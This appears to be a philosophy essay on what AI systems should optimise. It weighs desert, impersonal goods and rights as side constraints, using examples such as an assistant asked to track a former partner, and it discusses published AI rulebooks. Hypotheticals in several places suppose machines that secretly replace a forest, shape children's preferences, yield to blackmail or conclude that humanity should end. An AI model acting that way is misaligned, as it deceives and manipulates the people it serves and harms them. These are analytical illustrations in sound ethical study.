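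In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989), G. A. Cohen argues that the important distinction is between choice and luck. In one of his examples, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, and Paul loves photography, which he can't afford. Paul could afford to fish as easily as Fred, but he can't help hating it. Cohen thinks Paul has a case for a subsidy. Dworkin would disagree, unless Paul regarded his love of photography as an unwelcome craving.

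None of the three would subsidise Louis. But to treat Paul as Cohen recommends, a machine would need information about whether he could have avoided his expensive taste, and his present preferences may look exactly like those of someone who acquired the taste on purpose.

### Reasons to leave desert out

Nobody chooses their genes or their parents, and Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that even the willingness to make an effort depends on a fortunate upbringing. If so, Ruth's kindness and Leo's dishonesty may both be products of luck, and a machine that rewards her and penalises him adds to the effects of luck. Many philosophers reply that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have causes, as long as they act for their own reasons. Philosophers have debated this for too long to expect a designer to settle it. But the dispute affects only credit and blame,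 since the diners could claim compensation from the restaurant whether or not anyone has free will.

A determinist can keep the useful part of desert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an interpretation from Henry Sidgwick, on which people deserve a reward for a service if rewarding them will encourage similar services. By the same reasoning, offenders deserve punishment if it will deter others. A machine could then move welfare from Leo to Ruth whenever that would lead more people to behave like her.

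The encyclopedia objects that the treatment a person deserves often differs from the treatment that would be most useful. Hanging an innocent man might deter a wave of crimes if everyone thought he was guilty. Punishing a popular culprit might cause only anger if everyone believed he was innocent. These cases refute Sidgwick's formula as an account of what "deserve" means, but they don't refute the proposal that machines should stop considering desert and attend to incentives instead. Someone who accepts that proposal can also support a firm rule against framing the innocent, on the two-level view.

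Amos and Boris are a harder case for the incentive view. Suppose nobody will ever hear who got the painkiller, and Boris is so shaken that he will never be careless again. Favoring Amos would then deter nobody, but most people would still prefer to help him.

Taking responsibility seriously can also be cruel. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson considers an uninsured driver who makes a reckless turn and causes a crash. If people must bear the consequences of their choices, it seems the ambulance crew is allowed to leave the driver to die by the road. Anderson is also concerned about people who give up paid work to look after relatives. They chose to do so, but it would be perverse to tell them their poverty is therefore their own affair.

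The objection is strong against a policy of leaving people to their choices, but weaker against giving desert a limited role. Kagan describes "moderates", who deny that anybody deserves to suffer but let blameless people go first when there isn't enough help for everyone. One simple way to do this is to discount benefits to people at fault. With a discount of 20 per cent, saving the driver's life counts for 800 units instead of 1,000, and the crew should certainly still stop. Greater need can also outweigh Kagan's discount. If Tom's benefits count for 60 per cent of their full value and Larry's for 80 per cent, then 15 units for Tom are worth 9 and 10 units for Larry are worth 8, so Tom should get the help even though he is more at fault.

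Giving even slightly less weight to the welfare of people who caused their own misfortune requires judging how much each person is to blame. An AI system would need information about whether a heavy drinker was careless or addicted, and whether a speeding driver was showing off or rushing to see a dying parent. Getting it would mean investigating everyone's past, and mistakes would hurt people who were already in trouble. These are good practical reasons for a designer to ignore desert in most decisions, even if desert matters in itself.

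### Judgements about drinkers and jaywalkers

Even if a designer leaves desert out of a system, the public's preferences may reintroduce it. People who think heavy drinkers should wait longer for a kidney have a preference about outcomes, and a system that satisfies all-things-considered preferences has to count it. Researchers were already building such judgements into algorithms in the 2010s.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, studied kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. When sets tie, the researchers used public opinion to choose between them.

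One hundred people first said which facts about patients a policy should consider. Fifty-three responses named health-related behaviour, such as diet or drug use, and only five said that a policy should ignore it. Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had taken either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Among the otherwise healthy 70-year-olds, the light drinker won 56.1 per cent of comparisons and the heavy drinker won 23.6 per cent. A 70-year-old light drinker with cancer in remission won 36.3 per cent, so heavy drinking counted against a patient more than cancer did.

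Freedman and colleagues turned these choices into scores and ran simulations. Without the scores, about 62 per cent of patients of each kind found a match. With them, the most favoured kind of patient found a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured, though the overall proportion hardly changed. The scores mainly affected patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type. Only the order of the scores mattered much, since nearly equal scores in the same order had almost the same effect. Freedman and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept and advised against using their scores in a real exchange.

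Some respondents may have blamed heavy drinkers for their illness, while others may have expected them to go back to drinking and ruin the new kidney. The first reason is about responsibility, but the second is a prediction about welfare, and we can't tell from their choices whether the respondents were thinking about desert.

The Moral Machine, an online game, raised the same problem on a much larger scale. Players decided whom a driverless car should kill when its brakes failed. Awad and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, analysed nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players tended to spare pedestrians crossing legally rather than those crossing illegally. This tendency was weaker in poorer countries and those with weaker institutions.

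The players had to sacrifice somebody, so their choices don't show that they thought jaywalkers deserve to die. Someone who thinks jaywalking should be punished with a small fine can still use it to break a tie, as with Amos and Boris. Other players may have wanted to support a useful traffic rule. If a car followed the average opinion in each country, a pedestrian who stepped carelessly off the kerb would lose more protection in one country than in another.

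*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) pays more attention to disagreement than earlier work did. It learns a range of preferences from people's answers and draws from that range to set priorities, instead of reducing everyone's answers to a single set of scores. This represents the public more faithfully, but the public's opinions about drinkers can still be mistaken. Similarly, training language models to count past unhealthy habits against patients, as most people did in the study by Hosseini and colleagues, would not show that people were right to do so.

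The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an extreme example to show that popular judgement can't justify a claim about desert. A terrorist blows up an elementary school, and most of his community admire him for it, but he doesn't deserve their admiration. Correcting their factual mistakes wouldn't necessarily change their judgement, because they may know exactly what he did.

Ruth and Leo's neighbours could be just as wrong about who deserves what. If Leo were charming and Ruth were not, most of them might sincerely prefer (2, 10) to (10, 2). A machine that judged desert by their preferences would then move welfare from Ruth, the nurse, to Leo, who sold the fake medicine.

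## Nature, art and knowledge as goods apart from anyone's welfare

Nora could complain that the hospital never gave her a chance, and Ruth that the machine gave her welfare to Leo. If a species of moss dies out in a valley nobody visits, there may be nobody to complain, but some people still think the world is worse without it. They consider the moss an impersonal good, meaning something valuable apart from its effect on anyone's welfare.

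Welfarists value forests, paintings and scientific discoveries too, because these things feed, cure and delight people. The dispute is about whether such things have any value apart from those effects.

### Two worlds that nobody sees

Henry Sidgwick wrote that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. G. E. Moore disagreed in *Principia Ethica* (1903), and *The Last Man* (Lamb, 2018) quotes the passage at length. Moore imagines one world with the finest mountains, rivers and sunsets you can think of, and another that is a heap of filth. Nobody has ever seen either world or ever could. Moore still thought it better for the beautiful world to exist, and he thought we should do what we could to produce it rather than the other.

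Welfarists suspect that our intuition about this example comes from imagining ourselves as observers, even though nobody is supposed to see either world. To compare the worlds, we have to picture them, and picturing a sunset is pleasant while picturing filth is disgusting. This is a good reason to distrust the intuition, but it doesn't refute it. We can picture an avalanche on an uninhabited planet and still easily judge that it hurts nobody, so picturing a scene doesn't always stop us from judging it as one without observers.

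Moore later changed his mind. By 1912 he thought that nothing could be good in itself unless it included some feeling and some other form of consciousness, and in 1942 he wrote that no state of affairs could be good unless somebody was having an experience. This still isn't welfarism, because requiring a good outcome to include an experience doesn't make the outcome's value depend on how good the experience is for the person having it.

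### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last survivor of a worldwide collapse, who kills every animal and plant he can, perhaps painlessly. A common liberal principle permits people to do as they wish as long as they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man breaks neither condition, since there are no other people left. Routley thought that the man still acts wrongly, and that the principle is therefore false.

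A welfarist who counts animals can object to what the last man does, because the animals he kills would have gone on living. We can remove this complication by having him destroy only plants. His motive also complicates the example. He seems to act for no particular reason, so perhaps we are condemning his character, which Ng would assess separately from the consequences.

The people in Routley's second example have better motives. Radiation has made everyone sterile, and the last people, who are still numerous, replace the remaining forests with quarries and plantations. They may be meeting reasonable needs, but Routley thinks they behave badly too. Lamb points out that this case, unlike the first, sets real benefits to people against whatever value the forests have in themselves. Anyone who agrees with Routley must think that the forests matter enough to outweigh some of those benefits,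 or that it is wrong to destroy them whatever the benefits.

The second possibility makes both of Routley's examples weaker evidence against welfarism than Moore's. You might think the last man should leave the trees alone, out of humility or respect, without thinking that an empty planet is better with trees than without them. Routley's original paper doesn't mention intrinsic value.

Don Mannison, an early critic whom Lamb quotes, asked what Routley could say to people who didn't share his intuition. Mannison himself thought that a world without valuers would contain no values. People disagree about such cases. Stanley Benn, a colleague of Routley's, asked his audience in 1974 to suppose that humanity was certain to perish next Christmas Day. Benn thought that anyone who cared about art would also regret it if some outstanding works perished at the same time, but Lamb doubts that many people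 would.

### Great art that nobody needed

In *Good-for-nothings*, Wolf (2010) finds Moore's view implausible. If human life had ended, she sees nothing further to regret in the loss of the Louvre. Yet she also rejects welfarism, using examples from a world that still has people in it.

One of Wolf's examples is Gerrit Dou, a seventeenth-century Dutch painter. If Dou had become a chemist, the people who bought and studied his pictures would have found others just as rewarding, since there were plenty of other Dutch masters. Dou might have been just as happy. So perhaps nobody would have been worse off, but Wolf thinks it would still have been a great shame. If she is right, one history can be better than another even if everyone fares equally well in both.

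Wolf also argues that welfarists explain the value of art backwards. Many people enjoy Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* more than George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, and recommend it to more of their friends. A welfarist can say that *Middlemarch* also benefits its readers in another way, perhaps by developing their minds. But the welfarist then has to explain why that development improves a person and expert knowledge of celebrity gossip doesn't. Wolf suspects that reading *Middlemarch* is good for us because it is a good book, and not the other way round.

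In *On Susan Wolf's "Good-For-Nothings"*, Bramble replies that particular works do more for particular people than Wolf allows. Bramble loves the songs of the harpist Joanna Newsom. Without her, the radio would have played somebody else, whom Bramble would almost certainly have liked less. Her music also led Bramble to other artists, whom Bramble then recommended to friends. Almost every great work has admirers like this, so some people would probably have had less joy in their lives without Dou.

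Bramble adds that a work can count as good if it makes someone's life better in some way, even if a substitute would have raised that person's lifetime welfare just as much. But this doesn't help a welfarist rank outcomes. If everyone's overall welfare is the same with Dou as without him, a welfarist has to call the two histories equally good, however many people his paintings delighted.

Bramble argues that the greatest pleasures, such as those of reading *Middlemarch*, are often hard to notice. A thriller may make your palms sweat, but a great novel, if you understand it, gives you more pleasure with fewer outward signs. Great works also offer pleasures unlike any others, and Bramble thinks a new kind of pleasure adds far more to a life than repeating an old one. This could be true, but it is hard to test if people can fail to notice their own pleasures.

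Bramble rejects the idea that *Middlemarch* is good for us because we would want to read it if we were well informed. It seems more likely that we want to read the book because we have seen how good it is for us. That is awkward for a preference-satisfaction target, which gives the book weight only to the extent that people want to read it.

Wolf accepts that art needs a possible audience. She wouldn't preserve a painting locked in a vault that would destroy it if anyone touched the door, because nobody could ever appreciate it. Bramble answers with a painting buried where people could dig but nobody ever will. People could appreciate this one, but it doesn't seem worth preserving either. Bramble concludes that people's experiences of art are probably what is valuable. Wolf could reply that art needs an audience to have value, but that the audience doesn't determine how much value it has.

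Knowledge requires a knower, so Moore's empty worlds can't test its value. Suppose instead that a historian could spend a month either identifying the author of an anonymous ballad or doing crosswords. She would enjoy both equally, and nobody else would ever hear about either. If the month of research makes for the better outcome, welfarism is false. Sidgwick thought that people admire knowledge roughly in proportion to its usefulness, allowing for the pleasures of curiosity and for discoveries that prove useful much later. When a study seems to have no use, they tend to complain of wasted effort. This fairly describes arguments about research budgets, but it doesn't settle whether knowledge has value of its own, since something can have such value and still not be worth its cost.

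### What people will pay for a place they never visit

A system built to satisfy preferences can give weight to a forest without settling whether Moore or Sidgwick was right. It counts the preferences of people who enjoy walking there and of people who want the forest to exist but will never visit. Environmental economists call the value based on the second kind of preference existence value, or passive use value. That preference may still concern other people's welfare. The *Resources* article *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill* mentions two possible motives, a wish for future generations to enjoy the place and a simple sense of stewardship. Only the second requires thinking that the place is good apart from anyone's welfare.

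Passive use doesn't show up in what people buy or where they travel, so economists have to ask people about it. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, describe the survey they carried out for the state of Alaska to put a price on the harm.

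The questionnaire took 18 months to develop, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then visited a random sample of American homes and completed 1,043 interviews, a response rate of 75 per cent. Each interview took about 40 minutes. Respondents saw maps and photographs, though none of oiled birds, and learned that the spill had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds but threatened no Alaskan bird species with extinction. The interviewer then described a programme in which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years, which would prevent a second spill of this kind. Respondents also heard respectable reasons for voting against it, such as having better uses for the money.

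Each household then said how it would vote if the programme meant a single extra tax payment. The researchers assigned the amount at random:

| Tax payment | Share voting for the programme |
|---|---|
| $10 | 67% |
| $30 | 52% |
| $60 | 51% |
| $120 | 34% |

Interviewers then asked people who voted yes about a higher amount, and people who didn't about a lower one. Carson and colleagues used both answers to estimate that the median household would pay about $30. They multiplied this by the number of English-speaking households in the country to get $2.8 billion.

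That total is deliberately low. A machine that adds up preferences would need the mean, which is higher because some households would pay far more than $30. The most cautious estimate of the mean is about $54, which gives a total of $4.87 billion. A less cautious estimate gives $7.19 billion, so the choice of average can more than double the weight given to the Sound.

Dollars are also an imperfect measure of how much people care. Richer respondents would pay more, so a machine that treated these payments as utilities would give their wishes more weight. About a third of respondents thought they were at least somewhat likely to visit Alaska one day, and some of them may have been thinking of their own holidays. Others voted no because they thought Exxon should pay, so their votes are weak evidence of how much they valued the birds.

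Still, the survey shows that a preference-satisfaction target can protect a place that most people will never see, even when the place does nothing for their welfare. Suppose a household in Ohio would pay $30 to prevent a second spill, and the spill happens without anybody there hearing of it. Their lives go no worse, but the machine counts the outcome as worse because they didn't want it. Dworkin's filter would discard their preference as external.

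### Russell on animals and the environment

Russell relies on wants of this kind, since his machine takes animals into account only to the extent that people care about them. In *Human Compatible*, he adds that people often harm the environment through short-sighted decisions that also go against their own interests, and that a machine that planned further ahead would help them adopt better policies. If people came to care much more about animals, even at some sacrifice to themselves, the machine would adapt.

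Foresight is a good answer where people need what they are destroying. Fishermen who empty the sea will soon have nothing to catch, and a far-sighted machine would tell them to stop. But foresight gives the machine no reason to protect a moss that nobody will miss. The machine would also protect nature less if people came to care less about it.

### An old forest and its copy

Suppose an ancient forest stands on top of a mineral deposit, and mining the deposit would produce 25,000 units of utility. Ten thousand people walk in the forest, and each gets 2 units from their walks. Another 100,000 never go there but want the forest to survive, and each would lose 0.3 units if it didn't. Together, these people would lose 20,000 + 30,000 = 50,000 units if the forest were destroyed, so a machine that adds up utilities leaves it alone.

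Now suppose the machine can mine the deposit and then build a copy of the forest that walkers can't tell from the original. If the walkers care only about the walk, they lose nothing. The only units left to count against the mine are the 30,000 from people who want the old forest to survive, and these are still enough to save it.

In *Faking Nature* (1982), the philosopher Robert Elliot compared restored landscapes to forged paintings and argued that part of what we value in a landscape is how it came to be there. This would explain why people might mind even a perfect copy. A machine that measured only people's experiences couldn't take account of a landscape's origin. It would do best to make the switch secretly, because it would then gain 25,000 units and lose none. A machine that follows preferences in Russell's sense has no such reason for secrecy, because people want the forest itself.

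But wants can fade. Say that each year people care a little less, so that after t years the forest's advantage over the copy is

100,000 × (0.3 − 0.01t) units, for t up to 30.

After five years this has fallen to 25,000, and the machine is indifferent between mining and leaving the forest alone. After six it is 24,000, and the machine should start mining. After 30 years the old forest has no more weight than the copy, and a gain of a single unit would be enough reason to cut it down, even though the trees may be in exactly the same condition as at the start. Carson and colleagues got almost identical results when another organisation repeated their survey two years later, but that doesn't show the results would hold over a generation.

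A preference-satisfaction machine might still have some reason to keep the forest. People could come to care about it again, and nobody can bring back an ancient forest. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a later generation will care as much as the first one did, the forest is worth an expected 3,000 units more than the copy. That would rule out cutting it down for a trivial gain, but not for a gain of 25,000 units.

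Preferences in Russell's sense also cover complete futures, so people alive today can want the forest to be standing in a thousand years. If the machine keeps counting their preferences after they die, the forest could keep its 30,000 units, and later generations would have to give up the minerals to satisfy the dead. If it counts only the living, the forest loses its protection as its admirers die. The machine might speed this up by showing schoolchildren films of the copy, much as it could teach villagers to want less.

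Most people who want an ancient forest to survive want it to survive even if they stop caring about it. If you told a conservationist that her grandchildren wouldn't care about the forest, she would probably be more worried, because she thinks they would be failing to see its value. An AI system built to satisfy preferences can record how strongly she wants the forest to survive, but it has no way to represent her belief that the forest would be worth keeping even if everyone stopped wanting it.

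### Whose taste would protect the forest

A designer could protect the forest by adding 30,000 units to the score of any outcome in which it survives. The forest would then still be standing in year 30, even though nobody would want it by then. If mining would benefit all 110,000 people, the rule would violate the Pareto principle by leaving each of them worse off, by about 0.23 units on average. The penalty for opening private letters could violate the principle in the same way.

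A defender of preference satisfaction will object that nobody wants the forest by year 30, so the 30,000 units can only come from the designer, and presumably reflect the designer's fondness for trees. Another designer might add units for cathedrals or neat lawns. People would have to live around these things forever, and pay for them, because of a past designer's taste. This worry has a precedent, since governments have driven people off their land to create nature reserves.

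A designer who counts only what people want has also chosen a number for an unwanted forest, which is zero. Pointing this out doesn't help much, because people can change the forest's weight under that rule by coming to want it, but they can't change a fixed bonus.

Some defenders of welfarism hold that the idea of value apart from anyone's welfare makes no sense, because "valuable" means valuable to people. Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, object to settling the matter by definition. Ordinary usage doesn't restrict the word "value" in this way, so anyone who proposes the restriction is making a claim about what matters, which other people can reject.

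Calling the designer's view a taste also assumes what is in dispute. Wolf writes that when we look at a mountain range or a meadow, it can seem that we have found something worth caring about, and that our pleasure is a response to it. If that impression is sometimes correct, a designer who protects the forest may be right about its value in a way that someone who merely likes lawns is not. Tasioulas similarly denies that human rights could cover all of AI ethics, partly because AI affects the environment in ways that matter beyond human concerns.

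The defender's objection is more convincing as a claim about who should decide what the machine pursues. Designers can be wrong about what is valuable, and a capable machine would impose their mistake on everyone for as long as it ran. That is a reason to let the machine follow people's wants, but it doesn't support the claim that the forest became worthless when people stopped wanting it.

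## Placing rights outside the preference calculation

A person, unlike a forest, can object to what a machine does to her. Suppose Greg asks his AI assistant to find out where his former partner, Ines, lives and to keep him informed of where she goes. He misses her and doesn't want to hurt her, and he would gain 10 units of utility from knowing. Ines doesn't want him to know, and she would lose 8 units if he did, even if she never found out.

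An assistant that served Greg alone, like Russell's loyal machine, would start searching. So would one that added up both people's utilities, since the total rises by 2. A filter on hostile preferences wouldn't stop it, because Greg bears Ines no ill will. The more obsessed he becomes, the more utility he gets from tracking her and the stronger the case for helping him, though most people would think the opposite.

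### What the machine computes

Amartya Sen's *Rights and Agency* (1982) proposed a goal-rights system, in which rights violations count among the things that make an outcome bad. The penalty of 5 for opening private letters was a simple example. Applying the same penalty to tracking Ines gives 10 − 8 − 5 = −3, so the assistant refuses. But if Greg's obsession raised his gain to 14 units, the score would be 1 and the assistant would help him.

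Under Robert Nozick's side constraints, by contrast, the machine first rules out every act that would violate someone's right, then picks the best of the remaining acts, by adding up preferences if the designer likes. It never compares Greg's gain with Ines's right, so it makes no difference whether he would gain 10 units or 10,000. The designer can still be a welfarist about outcomes.

Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any set of principles that would allow it. A machine could apply a simplified version by listing possible principles, finding the strongest complaint any one person would have against each, and following the principle whose strongest complaint is weakest. If assistants find former partners on request, Ines can complain that she has no way to leave someone. If they refuse unless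 the other person agrees, Greg can complain that he has to live without knowing where she is. Her complaint seems much stronger.

Complaints don't add up across people. In Scanlon's example, a technician named Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his. The surveyor in the tunnel would be safe for the same reason, however many commuters wanted the road open.

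The machine can't measure complaints by utility, though. Greg loses 10 units if it refuses and Ines loses 8 if it tracks her, so on that measure he has the stronger complaint. Scanlon avoids this result because he allows reasons that aren't about how much a person loses, such as Ines's wish to control who can find her. A designer who adopts contractualism therefore needs an account of which reasons are good, and can't derive it from people's utilities.

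### One violation to prevent five

Now suppose a man named Viktor is secretly tracking five other women. Ines lives in his building and doesn't know about it. The assistant could work out where he keeps his equipment by following her phone, and the police could then stop him. Each woman he tracks loses 8 units, and each case is also a violation worth 5.

The goal-rights machine compares a loss of 13 with a gain of 5 × 13 = 65, so it tracks Ines. Sen probably wouldn't see this result as a problem. In his own example, Donna learns that a racist gang plans to beat up a shopkeeper named Ali at a lonely spot. She can find out where Ali has gone only by breaking into another man's office and reading a message there. Sen thinks she should break in, and argues that a theory made up only of constraints can't explain why.

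Nozick called the policy of minimising rights violations a "utilitarianism of rights", and rejected it because people have separate lives. Ines and the five women are not parts of a larger being that loses once and gains five times, so the women's gain doesn't make up for what happens to her. A machine with side constraints can warn the five women or report Viktor, but it leaves Ines's phone alone. Critics find this paradoxical, because if violations are so bad, it is odd to forbid the act that would leave the fewest. Nozick left open whether constraints still hold when keeping them would lead to catastrophe.

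A goal-rights machine is also easy to blackmail. Greg could threaten to publish five strangers' addresses unless the assistant finds Ines, and if the machine assessed the threat as credible, it would comply. He would gain nothing by threatening a machine with a constraint. This favours constraints for any system used by millions of people, since some of them will quickly learn which threats work.

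Sen suggested a compromise in which the value of an outcome depends partly on who is judging it, so an agent can count its own violations more heavily than other agents'. If the assistant multiplies the penalty for its own violations by *k*, tracking Ines costs 8 + 5*k*, which exceeds 65 once *k* is above 11.4. The compromise assumes we can tell which violations are the assistant's own, but that is unclear when a developer runs a million copies of it. If five other copies were about to track five people, a copy that stopped them could be preventing either other agents' violations or its own.

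Contractualism could forbid or permit following Ines's phone. Each of the five women has the same complaint as Ines when their complaints are compared one at a time. Scanlon allows numbers to break such a tie when a rescuer must choose whom to save, but following Ines's phone is something the assistant does to her, and a principle that permitted it would expose everybody to the same treatment. But suppose that six people consider the principle before any of them knows who will be in Ines's position. Each has a five-in-six chance of being tracked without the principle and a one-in-six chance with it, so all six would accept it. The patients in Harris's survival lottery argue the same way, and anyone who thinks the lottery wrongs the healthy person it selects should also let Ines complain after the fact.

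### When the machine is unsure

Greg and Ines might have a child, and Ines might have agreed to share her location on the days when they hand the child over. In that case, tracking her costs nothing and violates nothing. Let *p* be the probability that she hasn't agreed. The goal-rights machine gives tracking an expected score of

10 − 13*p*

and will go ahead unless *p* is above about 77 per cent. It would therefore track Ines while thinking it three times as likely as not that it was violating her privacy. Raising the penalty from 5 to 100 lowers the threshold to about 9 per cent.

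The machine could ask her first. It would get the 10 units only if she agreed, so its expected score would be 10(1 − *p*), which is 3*p* higher than if it tracked at once. If the chance that she refuses is 75 per cent, asking is worth 2.25 units. At 5 per cent, it is worth only 0.15, so even a slight inconvenience would outweigh it, a drawback the machine shares with Russell's robot.

Uncertainty is harder to handle with side constraints. A machine that refused to run any risk of violating a right could hardly give street directions, since somebody might use them to follow a former partner. Forbidding only acts above some level of risk, say 5 per cent, leads to contradictions, as the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith pointed out in 2006. If two independent requests each carry a 4 per cent risk, the machine may grant either one. But the chance that at least one violates a right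 is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 per cent, so it may not grant both. Granting a thousand such requests would produce about 40 violations, although each one passed the test. The designer can apply the limit to the whole policy instead, but must then decide how many violations a policy may cause, which constraints were supposed to make unnecessary.

The contractualist looks for a policy for doubtful cases that people on both sides could accept. The assistant might pass a message to Ines and let her decide whether to answer, as charities that trace lost relatives often do. This gives Greg a chance of contact without revealing Ines's address. The policy needs some flexibility, because the user might instead be Ines, who has fled a violent Greg and wants to know whether he has moved nearby. She would have good reason to reject a ban on searching for former partners, and even better reason to reject a rule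 that notified Greg of her search.

### Contractualist proposals for AI

Most AI proposals that depart from preference satisfaction are contractualist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each system with standards that suit its social role. They think everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate those standards, and that the result would be many systems with different norms. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. Few people think a good secretary would follow the boss's former wife around town, so Greg's assistant refuses. A mountain-rescue drone has a different role, so it is allowed to search for people who never agreed to be searched for.

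However, people can still disagree about which role an assistant should have. Private detectives also have a role, and some of them would take Greg's money. To decide that an assistant should be more like a secretary than a detective, the negotiators need to hear from people like Ines, who may have no connection with the product.

Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk based on work with Geoff Keeling, makes those people central. Many developers try to align AI with human intentions, or to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel objects that neither aim gives enough guidance when several parties are involved, and that both have the wrong kind of justification because they overlook the need to justify a system's actions to the people it affects. On the alternative account, the right principles are whatever a fair process produces. A system could then be misaligned even though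 it did exactly what its user intended, as Greg's assistant would be if it found Ines for him.

This treats Ines as someone with a claim, much as Broome's theory of fairness does, and her claim doesn't depend on how strongly she feels. But a fair process can still produce a bad principle. If the participants sincerely agreed that former partners have no right to privacy, Gabriel would have to accept the principle or say that the process wasn't fair. The second answer suggests that we judge the process partly by its results.

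Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, describe how a machine might work out what people would agree to. In the ideal case, everyone affected bargains with full information and unlimited time. One way to measure the mutual benefit of an agreement is to multiply the gains:

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ

Each Δu is the utility one person gains compared with having no agreement. Choosing the option with the largest product of these gains is the Nash bargaining solution. Like the product of utilities, it favours even divisions. Tracking isn't a possible deal, because it would leave Ines worse off than no agreement. Multiplying gains also avoids comparing people's utilities, since measuring Greg's on a scale ten times as large multiplies every product by ten and doesn't change their order.

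Real machines can't compute this for every decision, so Levine and colleagues suggest substitutes that take less computation. The machine can simulate a negotiation, consider what would happen if everybody acted in the same way, or follow a rule that sums up earlier agreements. It chooses the method with the highest expected mutual benefit minus a penalty for the computation used. The scale of each person's utilities matters again in this formula, because multiplying Greg's utilities by ten makes the penalty a tenth as large relative to the benefit. The designer would therefore have to fix the units of utility, which the Nash solution had made it possible to ignore.

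Rules have the same status here as on the two-level view, except that they stand in for agreements instead of total welfare. This difference is smaller than it looks, because Levine and colleagues assume that mutual benefit consists of satisfied preferences or welfare, though they say much of their account would still hold under another ideal, including Scanlon's.

Ines's protection depends on the baseline. If Greg has hidden a tracker in her car and the machine treats the present situation as the baseline, he loses 10 units when the tracker is removed and can demand something in return. Levine and colleagues require agreements to be free of deception, manipulation and coercion, which should rule this out. But deciding what counts as coercion requires a view about what Greg is entitled to do, so rights are part of the calculation before anybody bargains. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts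 for artificial intelligence?*, would replace bargaining with impartial deliberation. One advantage is that people who can easily walk away would no longer get better terms.

### Boundaries, niceness and safety

In the essay *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes niceness from respect for boundaries. Niceness, roughly, is caring about what others want and helping them get it. Respecting boundaries means leaving alone what belongs to others. A very nice machine could weigh Greg's and Ines's wishes with great sympathy and still track her. A machine that cared nothing for Ines could refuse to track her, just as a surly neighbour stays off your lawn.

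An AI built to satisfy preferences is designed to be nice. Carlsmith's distinction between niceness and respect for boundaries suggests that making the machine care more won't make it respect boundaries, and that boundaries may matter most between agents who don't share each other's goals. But even a machine that respected boundaries perfectly would still need to know where they lie, including whether Ines's location belongs to her.

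In *Deontology and Safe Artificial Intelligence*, William D'Alessandro doubts that binding a machine by duties would make it less dangerous, as some people hope. Many duty-based theories hold that causing harm is worse than failing to provide a benefit. Every child will suffer some harm, so a machine that took this asymmetry far enough might conclude that people shouldn't have children, and that humanity should come to a painless end. A related argument, from Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, leads to paralysis. Driving to the shops slightly alters the traffic, and so changes who will be in accidents for years to come. If harms count for more than benefits, it seems you should stay at home. More moderate theories let agents break their duties to prevent a catastrophe, but a machine that wrongly believed a catastrophe was coming could then do almost anything.

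These arguments are convincing against giving a capable machine an ethical theory and letting it act on whatever follows. They are weaker against a short list of forbidden acts. A rule against tracking people without their consent gives a machine no reason to prevent childbirth, and the machine can always obey it by declining to act. But that rule makes the machine safe only with respect to tracking, and D'Alessandro is right that a developer who wants safety has to aim at it directly.

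### The Model Spec and the constitution

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, comes closest to side constraints. OpenAI reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that users and developers can change most of the rules, and that firm limits remain only where people need protection. Instructions from higher in the chain of command override those from lower down, and only the Spec itself can set rules at the top, or "root", level.

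In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new text with the old. He reports that the stated purpose of root-level rules now puts more emphasis on preventing the model from exposing private personal information or breaking the law. Such rules would cover Greg's request, and as a user he couldn't override them. OpenAI also moved the rule about controlling side effects down to the user level, where an explicit instruction can override it. This gives less protection to third parties whom a task harms incidentally, although Mowshowitz mentions an opinion that nothing changes in practice.

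The Spec doesn't give the model the goal of minimising violations across the world. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, written before the reorganisation, explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and not one it wants models to pursue independently. A model that followed this wouldn't interfere with Ines's phone, even to stop Viktor. But not everything in the Spec is a constraint. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the value of minimising harm as respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of an action's foreseeable consequences. Another value, care, includes attention to the circumstances of those affected. Both values require judgement about people who aren't giving the instructions.

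A passage that Mowshowitz quotes forbids the model from treating its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. If this rule applied to Ines, a prediction that she would have agreed if asked could not justify tracking her. But the passage is about users, developers and OpenAI, and Ines is none of these.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, and *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as a crucial part of training that directly shapes the model's behaviour. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action, but the constitution also contains a few hard constraints, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. These have almost exactly Nozick's structure, because they limit what Claude itself does without giving it the goal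 of preventing others from doing the same. Claude should keep to a constraint even if this means someone will later retrain it to break that constraint.
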